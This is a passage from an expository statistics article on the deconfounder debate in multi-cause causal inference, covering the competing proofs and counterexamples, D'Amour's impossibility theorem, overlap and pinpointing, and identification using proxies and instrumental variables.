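Lemma 4 was also disputed. Its proof uses the fact that Z is computed from the causes and so adds no information about the outcome once the causes are known. A mediator normally does add information. For example, the number of cinemas showing a film helps predict its revenue even when the cast is known. Ogburn and colleagues objected that confounders such as genre normally add information too, so a Z that adds none should not be able to control for confounding either. Wang and Blei replied that no function of the causes adds information once the causes are known, whether or not there is confounding. This reply works if the causes determine the confounder exactly, because genre then adds nothing once the cast is known.

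Both sides agree that Z cannot contain a mediator that several causes affect, because such a variable is a collider and adjusting for it would make the causes dependent. They also agree that a problem arises when one cause affects another. If doctors prescribe a second drug to treat a side effect of the first, Z can make the prescriptions independent only by including the side effect, which may be part of how the first drug affects the patient.

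They disagreed about variables that lie downstream of a single cause. Independence among the causes does not exclude these, so Wang and Blei supplied a new proof. It assumes **pinpointing**, the condition that the observed causes determine Z exactly. Suppose that Z has two parts, a common part C and a part S that concerns only the first cause. The other causes carry no information about S beyond what C contains, so the first cause and C must determine S. By Bayes' rule:

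p(s | a₁, c) = p(s | c) × p(a₁ | s, c) / p(a₁ | c)

The left side must put all its probability on one value of S. Wang and Blei argue that this can happen only if C already determines S or if Z determines the first cause. A proper factor model allows neither, so Z cannot have a part like S. The argument does not apply to the common part because all the causes provide evidence about it.

The proof needs one more condition. It is enough that the first cause can take the same values whatever S is, which would follow from the overlap condition that Wang and Blei state for individual causes. To see why a condition is needed, suppose that S is either 0 or 1, and that the first cause lies between 0 and 1 when S is 0 and between 2 and 3 when S is 1. The first cause then determines S, although C does not determine S and Z does not determine the first cause.

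Ogburn and colleagues disagreed and replied with a case in which Z and a mediator are both functions of the same single cause, though they admitted that the case is causally degenerate. They also objected that anything computed from the causes comes after them, so it can count as a pre-treatment variable only in special settings, such as some kinds of clustering.

### The revised assumptions

In 2020 Wang and Blei rebuilt the argument around the stricter definition that they had developed from Imai and Jiang's suggestion. A **multi-cause separator** is a variable that makes all the causes independent of one another and contains no more information than this requires. It must also leave some random variation in every cause, which rules out the trivial choice of letting Z be the complete list of causes. The theory then needs two assumptions:

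1. There is a multi-cause separator U that, together with the measured covariates, makes the causes ignorable: (A₁, …, Aₘ) ⟂ Y(a) | U, X.
2. A single function f of the causes gives the value of every multi-cause separator: Z = f(A₁, …, Aₘ).

They prove from these assumptions that every multi-cause separator Z makes the causes ignorable, given X. By the second assumption, Z equals f(A₁, …, Aₘ). U is also a multi-cause separator, so it equals f(A₁, …, Aₘ) too. Z and U are therefore the same variable. U makes the causes ignorable by the first assumption, so Z does too.

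Single-cause variables are excluded because a separator must contain nothing superfluous. Suppose that U consisted of genre and the first actor's script judgment. Given both, the actors' appearances are independent. Averaging over script judgment within each genre changes the first actor's chance of appearing but leaves him independent of the others, so genre alone is enough to separate the causes. U therefore contained more than it needed, and script judgment drops out. If script judgment also affects revenue, the first assumption fails unless X includes it.

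The new proof is short because the assumptions leave little to prove. In 2019 Wang and Blei tried to derive joint ignorability from conditions on individual causes. In 2020 they assumed joint ignorability for a hidden variable and used pinpointing to ensure that the analyst would find that variable and no other.

### The counterexamples under the new assumptions

None of the examples from 2020 satisfies both assumptions. In the first, Z is an unrelated coin toss, which the causes do not determine. In the second, a patient with a dose of 0 of both drugs could come from either hospital, so the causes do not determine Z either. Ignorability given the hospital also fails in this example, which violates the first assumption. Ogburn and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the causes do not determine Z, and added a variant with a third cause, in which Z equals A₃. Wang and Blei answer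 that a pinpointed substitute cannot be a function of only one cause.

They present the 2020 theory as the same as that of 2019, only clearer. But they concede in a footnote that the second example satisfies the assumption about single-cause confounders as the journal article states it. They also give a repair for the old condition, which is to hold the other causes fixed as well:

Aⱼ ⟂ Y(a) | X, Vⱼ, (all the other causes)

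The medical example fails this test. Among patients who take the second drug, those who also take the first will not recover, and the rest will. Ogburn and colleagues correctly describe the new first assumption as stronger than the condition it replaces, since their second example satisfies the old condition but violates the new assumption.

More data on the causes would not necessarily expose such a violation. As Ogburn and colleagues note, one can add any number of causes to the first example and let Z be a factor that can be inferred from them. With enough added causes, the second assumption can hold as closely as desired. The first assumption still fails because the original two causes jointly predict W, a potential outcome, which data on the causes do not include.

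In an April 2020 update to their note, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the revised assumptions are sufficient for ignorability, and called the result "unsurprising and uncontroversial". In their summary, a factor model can recover the confounder if the confounder itself follows a factor model and the causes pinpoint it as the number of causes grows without limit. They added that pinpointing conflicts with overlap, so ignorability alone does not identify the causal effects.

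Wang and Blei deny having claimed that observational data can reveal truly unobserved confounders. The confounders in their theory are "effectively observed", because the causes contain them. The two sides still disagree about why the method works when it does. Ogburn and colleagues argue that it works when Z captures a structure common to the causes and the outcome, as in genetics, and that the independence of the causes given Z is merely a consequence. Wang and Blei reply that this independence defines the confounders the method targets and rules out mediators and colliders that involve several causes.

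### How plausible the new assumptions are

In *Substitute adjustment via recovery of latent variables*, Adams and Hansen (2024) conclude that the 2019 assumptions did not fully justify the claim. They consider the 2020 assumptions mathematically precise, but find it implausible that a finite number of causes could pinpoint Z.

The worked example with normal variables shows why, since the variance of Z given m causes was 1/(m + 1), which becomes small but never reaches zero. Increasing the total number of causes is not enough either. Grimmer and colleagues show that every confounder must affect infinitely many causes, and that its effects must not fade too quickly along the list. If a hidden variable affects only ten causes in the worked example, its variance given the causes stays at 1/11 however many unrelated causes the analyst adds. A confounder shared by ten actors out of a thousand therefore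 does not meet the requirement, even though it is multi-cause.

Adams and Hansen accept the consequence and work with an infinite list of causes. They also replace the idea of a smallest separator with a more concrete requirement, that Z can be recovered after leaving out any one cause. Genre passes this test if there are enough actors, because no single actor is needed to infer it. One actor's eye for scripts fails, because it can't be inferred from anyone else's appearances. Under these conditions, adjusting for Z gives the same answer as adjusting for all the other causes on the infinite list. They prove this as a result about regression and do not claim that the answer is a causal effect. Whether it is one depends on what the analyst knows about the application.

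In *Comment*, D'Amour (2019) proposes a more modest use of the original idea. He considers a setting with a specified causal graph, no single-cause confounders, and some extra covariates that are independent of the causes given the true confounder. He argues that if the causes are mutually independent given some function of the causes and these covariates, then they are also ignorable given that function. An analyst could use this result to check whether the data permit any unconfounded comparison, which they might not. But the analyst would proceed when a statistical test found no remaining dependence among the causes, and such tests often miss dependence that exists.

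Researchers still build on the 2019 result. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025), which adapts the method to treatments in neighbouring places, includes a lemma that connects factor models with ignorability "under weak regularity conditions". Its main theorem also assumes that the hidden spatial variable is sufficient, according to *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026).

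### What a counterexample can establish

The two-hospital example satisfies the journal article's assumption about single-cause confounders but contradicts the conclusion of Lemma 2, so the lemma was false as stated. No hospital has ever prescribed drugs this way, but a counterexample does not have to be realistic to refute a lemma. Even with unlimited data and a factor model that fits perfectly, an analyst cannot rely on the lemma to guarantee that the model captures shared confounders.

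The examples do not show how often the method fails on real data, or how large its errors are. The medical example works only because exactly half the patients were going to recover. If 60 percent were, the two prescriptions would differ 60 percent of the time and have a correlation of −0.2. A factor model would then have a correlation to detect, although it might still not find the right confounder. Ogburn and colleagues may be right to expect that counterexamples are the rule, but constructed cases are not evidence of how common failures are. The 2020 theorem, similarly, shows what follows from its assumptions but not how often they hold. Grimmer and colleagues therefore tested performance separately by rerunning all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers.

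## Why the observed data do not settle the causal effects

Even if the factor model is correct, and a hidden variable U accounts for all the correlation among the causes and all the confounding, an analyst still has to work out how much of the variation in the outcome comes from U and how much from the causes. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two examples and an impossibility theorem showing that the data can fail to determine this, even with an unlimited number of units. This work led Wang and Blei to add three theorems that avoid the problem by making further assumptions or narrowing the question.

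### Effects of opposite sign that fit the same data

In D'Amour's first example, every relationship is linear and every variable is normal:

U ~ Normal(0, σ_U²)

Aⱼ = αⱼ·U + noise, for each cause j

Y = β₁A₁ + … + βₘAₘ + γ·U + noise

The analyst wants the effects β. Nobody has measured U, so its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every αⱼ by a number c and dividing the standard deviation of U by c leaves the distribution of the causes exactly as it was. If γ stays the same, however, U now contributes less to the outcome (for c above 1). A change in the effects can make up for this:

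new β = β + γ·(1 − 1/c)·w

Here w is the list of coefficients that best predict U from the causes. Whatever the causes can predict of U's lost contribution becomes part of their effects, and the rest becomes part of the noise in Y. As long as the noise variance stays positive, the new effects fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. D'Amour calls the set of such solutions the **ignorance region**.

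Fixing the variance of U at 1 does not help, because γ is then free to vary and produces the same range of effects. The earlier example with three causes shows this. Each cause is U plus independent noise of variance 1, so the expected value of U given the causes is (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/4, with variance 1/4. Suppose a naive regression on a very large data set gives each cause a coefficient of 0.5 and leaves a residual variance of 4. If all three causes have the same effect β, the data require only that β + γ/4 = 0.5 and that the noise variance plus γ²/4 equals 4. Many explanations meet both requirements:

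| Effect of each cause (β) | Effect of U (γ) | Noise variance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.25 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |

Since the noise variance cannot be negative, γ must lie between −4 and 4, so β can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5, and the causes may be helpful, useless or harmful. In D'Amour's numerical example, the region of effects consistent with the data also included effects of the wrong sign and effects nearly twice as large as the true ones.

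### Why more causes need not help

With ten causes, the data do not determine the effects, even though they provide 66 variances and covariances and the model has only 33 unknowns. Of the 66, 55 involve only the causes. The other 11 are the variance of the outcome and its covariance with each cause, and they must determine 12 unknowns: the ten effects, γ and the noise variance of Y. Each further cause adds one covariance with the outcome and one effect, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

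D'Amour also examines what happens as the number of causes m grows without limit. He lets each effect and each weight αⱼ shrink in proportion to 1/√m, since otherwise the variance of the outcome would keep growing. The range of possible values of c then stays the same for every m, and a given c changes each effect by the same percentage. So if the data allow every effect to be reversed with ten causes, they also allow it with ten thousand. However, because the weights shrink, the causes in this sequence never determine U exactly.

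More informative causes do not remove the ambiguity either. Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2021), in *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, calculated the size of the ignorance region for a linear model in which the analyst knows how U relates to the causes. With one confounder, the true effect of changing the causes from a to a′ differs from the naive estimate by at most:

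s × | E[U | A=a′] − E[U | A=a] | / SD(U | A)

Here s is the residual standard deviation of the outcome in the naive regression, and SD(U | A) is the standard deviation of U given the causes. In the example, the maximum error for raising one cause by 1 is 2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 1, which matches the range from −0.5 to 1.5. If the noise in the causes had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, U could be estimated more precisely from the causes, but with s unchanged, the maximum error would rise to about 2.2. U would vary less among units with the same causes, so the data would put a weaker limit on how strongly U affects the outcome.

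With three causes, the maximum error is 1 for the effect of raising one cause by 1, and 3 for the effect of raising all of them by 1. With 99 causes of the original kind, these errors are 0.2 and 19.8. Adding causes can thus narrow the range for the effect of a single cause while leaving a wide range for the effect of changing all of them.

With a single cause, the error has no upper limit, because nothing in the data shows how much of the cause is due to U. The correlations among several causes supply this information and so limit the error. The naive estimate is correct for changes that leave the expected value of U unchanged, such as, in the example, raising one cause by 1 and lowering another by 1. For other changes, the naive estimate lies at the midpoint of the ignorance region, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error.

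### A confounder with a known link to the causes

D'Amour's second example removes one possible source of the ambiguity in the linear example, the unknown scale of U, by making U either 0 or 1. There are at least three causes, each also 0 or 1. Given U, the causes are independent and equally likely to be present. The data on the causes are then enough to work out how common U = 1 is, both overall and among units with any particular combination of causes.

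The following figures are invented. Let U = 1 mean severe illness, let a be a combination of drugs, and let Y = 1 mean recovery. Of all patients, 30 percent are severely ill. Of those who received a, 50 percent are severely ill and 60 percent recovered. The analyst knows these three figures exactly but cannot see which patients were severely ill. Write p for the unknown share of the patients on a who were severely ill and recovered:

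| Patients who received a | Did not recover | Recovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill (U = 0) | p − 0.1 | 0.6 − p | 0.5 |
| Severely ill (U = 1) | 0.5 − p | p | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so p lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The adjustment formula takes the recovery rate in each row and weights it by the share of such patients in the whole population:

P(Y(a) = 1) = 0.7 × (0.6 − p)/0.5 + 0.3 × p/0.5 = 0.84 − 0.8p

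If p is 0.5, all the severely ill patients recovered and only 20 percent of the mildly ill did, so giving everyone a would lead to a recovery rate of 0.44. If p is 0.1, the two rates are reversed and giving everyone a would lead to a recovery rate of 0.76. Every value in between fits the data equally well, including 0.6, the rate among patients who actually received a. More patients would not narrow the range, because the calculation already treats the three figures as exact. Medical knowledge could narrow it if, for example, we knew that severe illness cannot improve the chance of recovery. Then p would be at most 0.3, and the recovery rate would lie between 0.6 and 0.76.

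D'Amour works through a version with six causes in which U = 1 for 30 percent of units. The outcome depends on the causes only through how many are present. Each cause is as likely to be present when U is 1 as to be absent when U is 0. Knowing that a unit has exactly three causes therefore doesn't help predict its U, and for such combinations the ignorance region is a single point. For every other number of causes, the region is a range, nearly 0.3 wide when very few causes are present and nearly 0.7 wide when almost all are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

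He then simulated 15,000 units from this model and estimated the probability that Y = 1 if five particular causes were present and the sixth absent. He used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the data most probable, and added a weak penalty. The penalty pulled the strength of the relationship between U and Y, among units with the same causes, towards a value he chose. With so much data, a weak penalty normally makes little difference. Here it could move the estimate to arbitrary points in the ignorance region, because the data were equally probable throughout the region. When he added two proxy variables, which carry separate information about U, the penalty had a negligible effect.

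The experiment is a warning about flexible machine-learning models in particular. Their users routinely choose penalties and other settings to improve prediction, and in this situation those choices can determine the causal estimate without visibly changing the fit.

### Why pinpointing destroys overlap

If the causes determined U exactly, each combination of causes would occur in only one row, so the analyst could fill in the table, but the other row would contain no patients. A similar problem arises when the causes nearly determine U. Suppose only 1 percent of the patients who received a were severely ill, with the other figures unchanged. The recovery rate of that 1 percent could be anything from 0 to 1 without much effect on the overall rate of 60 percent. But it has a weight of 30 percent in the answer, which could then be from about 0.42 to 0.72. If 99 percent were severely ill, the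 answer could be from about 0.18 to 0.88. The second range is much wider than the range of 0.44 to 0.76 found when the causes said less about U.

Suppose U can take at least two values, and a function f gives its value for every combination of causes. Every unit with a given combination a then has U = f(a), so a is impossible at any other value of U. Overlap requires a to be possible at every value of U, so overlap fails.

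D'Amour proves the same result for causes that determine U only in the limit, as their number grows. Suppose each cause is present with probability 0.7 when U is 1 and 0.3 when U is 0. With six causes, many combinations could come from either group. With 100 causes, units with U = 1 almost always have more than 50 of them, and units with U = 0 almost always have fewer. The analyst can then infer U almost without error, but only because the combinations found in one group almost never occur in the other.

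In the film example, if a full cast list reveals that a film is an action film, no comedy can have that cast. Wang and Blei acknowledged in 2020 that overlap fails for the whole set of causes when those causes pinpoint the substitute confounder, and that their identification theorems therefore need further technical assumptions.

Wang and Blei argued in 2019 that many factor models satisfy overlap. In probabilistic principal component analysis, for instance, a cause can take any value whatever the hidden variable Z is, because the normal distribution covers the whole number line. Imai and Jiang reply that this concerns the true Z, whereas the analyst adjusts for ẑ, which is computed from the causes. Overlap therefore fails for ẑ even with few causes. Each set of causes a produces only one value of ẑ, so the data show the average outcome for a only at that value, where it equals the unadjusted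 average, E[Y | A=a].

### The impossibility theorem

D'Amour's theorem has three conditions:

1. An unobserved variable U accounts for all the confounding, and the causes are independent of one another given U.
2. The joint distribution of U and the causes is identified.
3. The analyst places no parametric restriction on how the outcome depends on U and the causes.

Under these conditions, the distributions of the potential outcomes Y(a) are identified only if, for almost every a, the distribution of Y(a) equals the distribution of Y among units that actually had causes a.

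The proof combines the two cases above. If the causes do not fully determine U, the data do not determine how U and Y are related among units with the same causes. Statisticians call this relationship, considered separately from each variable's own distribution, a **copula**. In the table, the totals are known and p stands for the copula. One possible copula makes U and Y independent given the causes, and the adjustment formula then returns the unadjusted average. If the true answer differs from that average, at least two answers fit the data. If the causes do fully determine U, overlap fails, unless U has only one value and so cannot confound anything.

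An analyst cannot rely on the exception for unconfounded causes, because the observed data cannot show that confounding is absent.

In his published comment on the deconfounder, D'Amour says the difficulty is that the method uses the causes in two conflicting ways, as measurements of the confounder and as treatments whose effects it estimates. If the causes measure the confounder with noise, the data do not determine the copula, and if they measure it perfectly, there are no comparable units from which to estimate the effects. He adds that neither of the deconfounder's main assumptions restricts the copula, since good fit involves only the observed variables and the absence of single-cause confounders involves only the link between the hidden variable and the causes.

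The theorem applies to the distribution of Y(a) for the whole population and all the causes, with no parametric assumptions and no extra data. Wang and Blei argue that their Theorems 6, 7 and 8 do not contradict it because they concern other quantities and make other assumptions. Theorem 6 concerns the difference between two average potential outcomes rather than their levels. D'Amour's linear example shows that such differences can be unidentified too, so Theorem 6 also needs its extra assumptions to identify the difference.

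All three theorems assume SUTVA, no unmeasured single-cause confounders, and pinpointing (which Wang and Blei called "consistency of substitute confounders" at the time). The statements below leave out measured covariates.

### Theorem 6: changing all the causes

Theorem 6 identifies the average effect of changing every cause at once, from a to a′. It replaces overlap with two restrictions. The substitute confounder must be piecewise constant, which means that it stays the same within regions of the causes and changes only at the boundaries between them. The outcome must also be separable, so that the causes and the confounder make separate contributions that add up:

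E[Y(a) | Z=z] = f₁(a) + f₂(z)

E[Y | A=a, Z=z] = f₃(a) + f₄(z)

These functions must have continuous derivatives. For causes that are either present or absent, Wang and Blei replace the first restriction by requiring that the same change in the causes also be possible somewhere without changing Z.

For example, suppose doctors give mildly ill patients up to 5 mg of each of two drugs and severely ill patients between 5 and 10 mg of each. Each milligram lowers blood pressure by 1 point, and severe illness raises it by 20. Average blood pressure is then 150 minus the total dose for the mildly ill, and 170 minus the total dose for the severely ill. Patients on 2 mg of each drug average 146, and patients on 8 mg of each average 154, so the drugs appear to raise blood pressure by 8 points. Within each group, however, average blood pressure falls by 1 point per extra milligram. The calculation in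 Theorem 6 adds up these slopes from 2 mg to 8 mg of each drug and leaves out the jump at 5 mg, which gives the correct answer, a fall of 12 points.

The calculation attributes all smooth changes in the outcome to the drugs and all jumps to the illness. If the drugs became harmful above 5 mg, the analyst would mistake this harm for confounding. If the drugs worked differently in severely ill patients, separability would fail, and the slopes from one group would not apply to the other. The analyst could not detect either problem from the data, because no mildly ill patient received a high dose.

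Ogburn and colleagues objected in 2019 that the theorem needs an unstated assumption about which function is smoother. Wang and Blei answered that the stated conditions are enough. A smooth function of a piecewise constant Z is also piecewise constant, so it can imitate a smooth effect of the causes only if it is constant, and then there is no confounding. Ogburn and colleagues later called the theorem largely correct but rejected its proof. They attribute the theorem's success to strong parametric assumptions, namely that the confounder only sorts units into clusters and that the effects are the same in every cluster.

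These assumptions exclude many of the models that the deconfounder might use. Imai and Jiang point out that because ẑ is a function of the causes, both restrictions depend on the choice of factor model. A model that assigns each unit to one of a few groups can meet the first restriction, but principal component analysis cannot, because its ẑ changes whenever a cause with a nonzero weight changes. Theorem 6 therefore does not resolve the ambiguity of the effects in the linear example. Imai and Jiang conclude that the restrictions may severely limit the method's practical use. Separability may still be reasonable in some fields. Wang and Blei give the example of genetics, where the effect of a variant on a trait often does not depend on ancestry.

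D'Amour considers this kind of parametric identification risky without strong prior knowledge. The data cannot settle the assumptions that determine the answer, so a good fit does not support them. He cites the Heckman selection model, a standard tool for data that are missing for reasons related to the outcome. In that model, different assumptions about how often the hidden variables take extreme values can lead to very different conclusions.

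The two sides also differ on whether an analyst would notice the problem. Wang and Blei recommend checking the posterior distribution, the range of effects that remain plausible given the data, which they expect to stay wide if the effect is not identified. D'Amour objects that if a model's parametric assumptions are strong enough to identify the effect, the posterior narrows to a single value as the data grow, even though other values fit the data equally well under other assumptions. These claims are compatible because they concern different models, but an analyst cannot tell from a narrow posterior alone whether the data or the assumptions made it narrow.

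### Theorem 7: changing only some of the causes

Theorem 7 identifies the average effect of changing a chosen subset of the causes while the others keep their natural values. It requires overlap only for the chosen causes. Wang and Blei's example is the change in average revenue from putting Meryl Streep and Sean Connery into a film. Here, overlap means that each combination of the two actors, including neither, is possible in every genre, even if a comedy could never have the entire cast of an action film.

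D'Amour notes that the remaining causes must then determine Z by themselves. In the film example, this means the rest of the cast must determine the genre. Suppose instead that the rest of the cast could occur in both an action film and a comedy. The two actors can appear in either genre, and within a genre their presence is unrelated to the rest of the cast, so the complete cast could also occur in both genres. This contradicts the assumption that the complete cast pinpoints the genre.

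Wang and Blei illustrate Theorem 7 with a Z that is a weighted sum of all the causes, and say that any subset smaller than the full set then satisfies overlap. With a finite number of causes, this Z does not come from a proper factor model, because causes whose weighted sum is fixed cannot vary independently. The theorem is more convincing for a few causes among a great many. The chosen subset must also be small enough not to reveal Z. If half of a very long cast list is enough to identify the genre, the theorem cannot give the effect of replacing that half.

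D'Amour also shows that the formula does not need a factor model. Since the remaining causes contain Z, the analyst can adjust for them directly:

P(Y(a₁, …, aₖ)) = E[ P(Y | A₁=a₁, …, Aₖ=aₖ, Aₖ₊₁, …, Aₘ) ]

Here Y(a₁, …, aₖ) is the outcome if the first k causes were set to a₁, …, aₖ and the rest stayed as they were. In the film example, the producer adjusts for the rest of the cast. A naive regression on all the actors also makes this adjustment when its linear form is correct.

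Theorem 7 also relies on the faulty lemmas from 2019. When Ogburn and colleagues add more causes to their two-prescription example, the overlap condition holds, but the estimated joint effect of the two drugs is wrong. The assumptions revised in 2020 exclude this example.

### Theorem 8: changes that leave the confounder alone

Theorem 8 concerns units that actually had causes a, and gives their average outcome under different causes a′. Its restriction is that both combinations must lead to the same substitute confounder:

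E[Y(a′) | A=a] = E[Y | A=a′], if f(a) = f(a′)

Units with causes a and units with causes a′ have the same value of the confounder, so the analyst can compare them directly. Suppose the confounder Z is the type of film. Wang and Blei explain that one could ask what a James Bond film would have earned with the cast of the Bourne films, since both are spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*.

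The theorem needs neither overlap nor separability, but it does not cover changes that cross the boundary between genres. It may also allow very few comparisons, because it compares only combinations of causes with the same value of Z, and these are rare if Z differs for almost every combination. Where such combinations exist, the factor model is used only to find them, because the estimate itself is an unadjusted average. Few casts occur more than once, so the producer would still need a model to estimate that average.

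### The objection of April 2020

Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the revised assumptions are sufficient for ignorability, but argued that these assumptions undermine the identification theorems. If Z = f(A), then E[Y | A=a, Z=z] is meaningful only when z = f(a), because no unit with A=a can have any other value of Z. For example, no parametric model can make E[Y | A=1, A²=10] meaningful. Before the revision, one could treat Z as a stand-in for a separate confounder and use a parametric model to fill in combinations of A and Z missing from the data. Under the revised assumptions, Z is the confounder itself, so those combinations are logically impossible.

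This is a valid objection to Theorem 6 as Wang and Blei state it. Their formula averages E[Y | A=a, Z] over all values of Z, including values that a rules out. In the blood pressure example, it requires the observed average among mildly ill patients on 8 mg of each drug, but the data include no such patients. The argument from slopes uses only the average outcome at doses that patients actually received, so it can still give the effect of the drugs if separability holds for the potential outcomes. It is still meaningful to ask what mildly ill patients' blood pressure would have been on 8 mg of each drug, because that is a question about an intervention.

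Ogburn and colleagues also find the undefined quantity in the proof of Theorem 7. The theorem's formula avoids this quantity because the formula holds only the chosen causes and Z fixed, and the overlap condition guarantees that every combination of their values can occur. The formula follows from the 2020 version of ignorability and the independence of the causes given Z. Ogburn and colleagues did not analyse Theorem 8, but the objection does not affect its result, which compares only combinations of causes that share the same value of Z.

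## Assumptions and extra data that make the effects identifiable

An analyst can identify effects despite the impossibility theorem by restricting the question to some of the causes, measuring another variable, assuming that some causes have no effect, or assuming a form for the outcome model. Each step adds assumptions, and the analyst can test only some of them with the data.

### Causes as proxies for one another

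In the earlier example, each of the three normally distributed causes equals the hidden confounder U plus noise of variance 1. A naive regression gives cause j the coefficient βⱼ + γ/4, which is its own effect plus a share of the effect of U. Suppose the three coefficients are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, and the residual variance is again 4. These values alone do not determine the effects. But if the analyst knows that the third cause has no effect on the outcome, its coefficient of 0.5 is entirely due to confounding. She can subtract 0.5 from the other two coefficients to obtain effects of 1 and 0.25.

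The third cause acts here as a **proxy variable**, a measured variable that carries information about a hidden confounder and satisfies stated independence conditions. The standard theory of proxies concerns a single cause and requires two proxies, one of which must not affect the outcome. D'Amour recommends collecting such variables. In *Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei argued that the causes can play this role themselves, and Wang and Blei (2021), in *A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding*, published a later version of the argument. They divide the causes into three groups, none of them empty:

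- **A_C**, the causes whose joint effect the analyst wants to know.
- **A_X**, causes that serve as an ordinary proxy for U and may affect the outcome.
- **A_N**, causes for which some function f(A_N) has no effect on the outcome. If a single cause has no effect, f can be that cause.

The theorem has three conditions:

1. f(A_N) ⟂ Y | U, A_C, A_X.
2. For given A_C, different values of f(A_N) go with different distributions of U.
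3. For given A_C, different values of A_X go with different distributions of f(A_N).

Conditions 2 and 3 are informal versions of a property called completeness. For condition 2, completeness means that the only function of U that averages to zero at every value of f(A_N) is the function that is always zero. If U has five categories, for instance, f(A_N) must take at least five values.

The analyst then looks for a function h that satisfies the following equation for all values of a_C and f (written here for averages, although the theorem covers whole distributions):

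E[Y | a_C, f] = E[h(a_C, A_X) | a_C, f]

She obtains the answer by averaging h over the population:

E[Y(a_C)] = E[h(a_C, A_X)]

Among units with the same U, f(A_N) carries no information about the outcome or A_X. Both sides of the first equation are therefore averages over U. The left side averages E[Y | a_C, U], and the right side averages E[h(a_C, A_X) | U]. The distribution of U changes with f. By completeness, the two averages can agree for every f only if the two quantities agree for every U. Averaging these quantities over the whole population gives the second equation.

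In the example, h is a₁ + 2.25·a₂. The analyst can find h by predicting the second cause from the first and third, then regressing the outcome on the first cause and this prediction. The coefficient 2.25 is the sum of the second cause's effect, 0.25, and the effect of U, 2. So this method gives the effect of the first cause but does not separate the second cause's effect from the confounder's.

Unlike Wang and Blei's earlier theorems, this result does not require pinpointing, so U can remain uncertain after the analyst has seen all the causes. But it covers only some of the causes at a time, because the rest must serve as proxies. Wang and Blei note that this is why it does not contradict D'Amour's theorem, which concerns all the causes together.

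Outside the linear normal case, h is hard to find. Wang and Blei prove that the deconfounder finds h implicitly if f(A_N) also has no effect in the fitted outcome model and the substitute confounder meets its own completeness condition.

### The need to know which cause has no effect

Wang and Blei say that the analyst need not know which function of the causes has no effect, only that one exists. The example suggests otherwise. Two explanations fit its coefficients exactly, and each includes a cause without an effect:

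| Cause with no effect | Effects of the three causes | Effect of U (γ) | Noise variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1, 0.25, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 0.75, 0, −0.25 | 3 | 1.75 |

Wang and Blei's theorem rules out the wrong row by assuming that the function with no effect in reality also has none in the fitted model. An analyst cannot ensure this without knowing the function, which she cannot learn from the data.

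Only the third condition involves observed variables alone, so she can examine it once she has chosen f. In a linear model, she would check whether A_X still helps to predict f(A_N) when A_C is held fixed. Condition 2 depends on the fitted factor model, and condition 1 on subject knowledge. Condition 1 may be plausible in genetics, where many variants probably have no effect on a given trait. If at least two causes have no effect, the theorem covers the effect of each individual cause, because one of the two remains available as a proxy when the other is under study.

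Wang and Blei also want to cover cases in which every cause matters. In one of their examples, bread and butter give pleasure only when served together, and they set f to 1 if exactly one of the two is served and to 0 otherwise. This f does not satisfy condition 1, because it helps to predict the outcome. When f is 1, there is no pleasure, but when f is 0, there may be, since both may have been served.

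A better example would be two brands of the same drug, where only the total dose matters. If the random variation in the two doses is normal with equal variance, the difference between the doses is independent of their total, given U. The difference must also depend on U, so doctors would have to raise the dose of one brand more than the other for sicker patients.

### Assuming that most causes do nothing

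Miao, Hu, Ogburn and Zhou make a stronger assumption that removes the need to know which causes have no effect. In *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020), they assume that at least half of the confounded causes have none. (Ogburn is also one of the deconfounder's main critics.)

Suppose there are five causes of the same kind as before, so confounding adds γ/6 to each coefficient. A naive regression gives coefficients of 1.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If at least three of the causes have no effect on the outcome, their coefficients all equal γ/6. Only 0.5 occurs three times, so γ is 3 and the effects are 1, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. When U influences some causes more than others, the confounding differs between coefficients, but the factor model gives the ratios between the confounding terms.

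The agreement among the three coefficients does not prove the assumption, because the regression would give the same five numbers if there were no confounding and three causes each had an effect of 0.5.

Even without the assumption, the method provides a valid test of whether any of the causes has an effect. If none did, all five coefficients in the example would be equal, because each would contain only confounding. They differ, so at least one cause has an effect. Equal coefficients, however, could mean either that no cause has an effect or that all five have the same effect.

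*Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) relaxes the assumption for data with several outcomes. The older rule requires more than half of the causes to affect none of the outcomes. The 2025 paper allows every cause to affect some outcomes and every outcome to depend on some causes, and proves that a linear model identifies all the effects if they are sparse enough. If the sparsity condition holds only in part, its method can still identify a core set of effects.

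### Extra variables

Miao and colleagues' other approach uses an auxiliary variable that does not directly affect the outcome. This can be a proxy for the confounder or an **instrumental variable**, which influences the causes, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the causes. A shortage of certain drugs might qualify if it changes what doctors prescribe and nothing else about their patients. Standard instrumental methods require as many instruments as there are causes, but this approach can use fewer because it also uses the factor model. Like their other approach, it therefore depends on assumptions about how the confounder and the causes vary together. Miao and colleagues applied both approaches to mouse data to look for genes that may cause obesity.

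Imai and Jiang consider an instrument W without a factor model. They assume that the causes and the confounder make separate contributions that add up, and write q(a) for the contribution of the causes. The confounder's contribution has the same average at every level of W, and they set that average to zero. This gives one equation for each level w:

E[Y | W=w] = sum over all a of q(a) × P(A=a | W=w)

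With m causes that are either present or absent, there are 2ᵐ unknown values of q(a), so W needs at least that many levels. Ten drugs would require 1,024 levels. The analyst can check from the data whether the equations have a unique solution, but not whether the instrument affects the outcome only through the causes.

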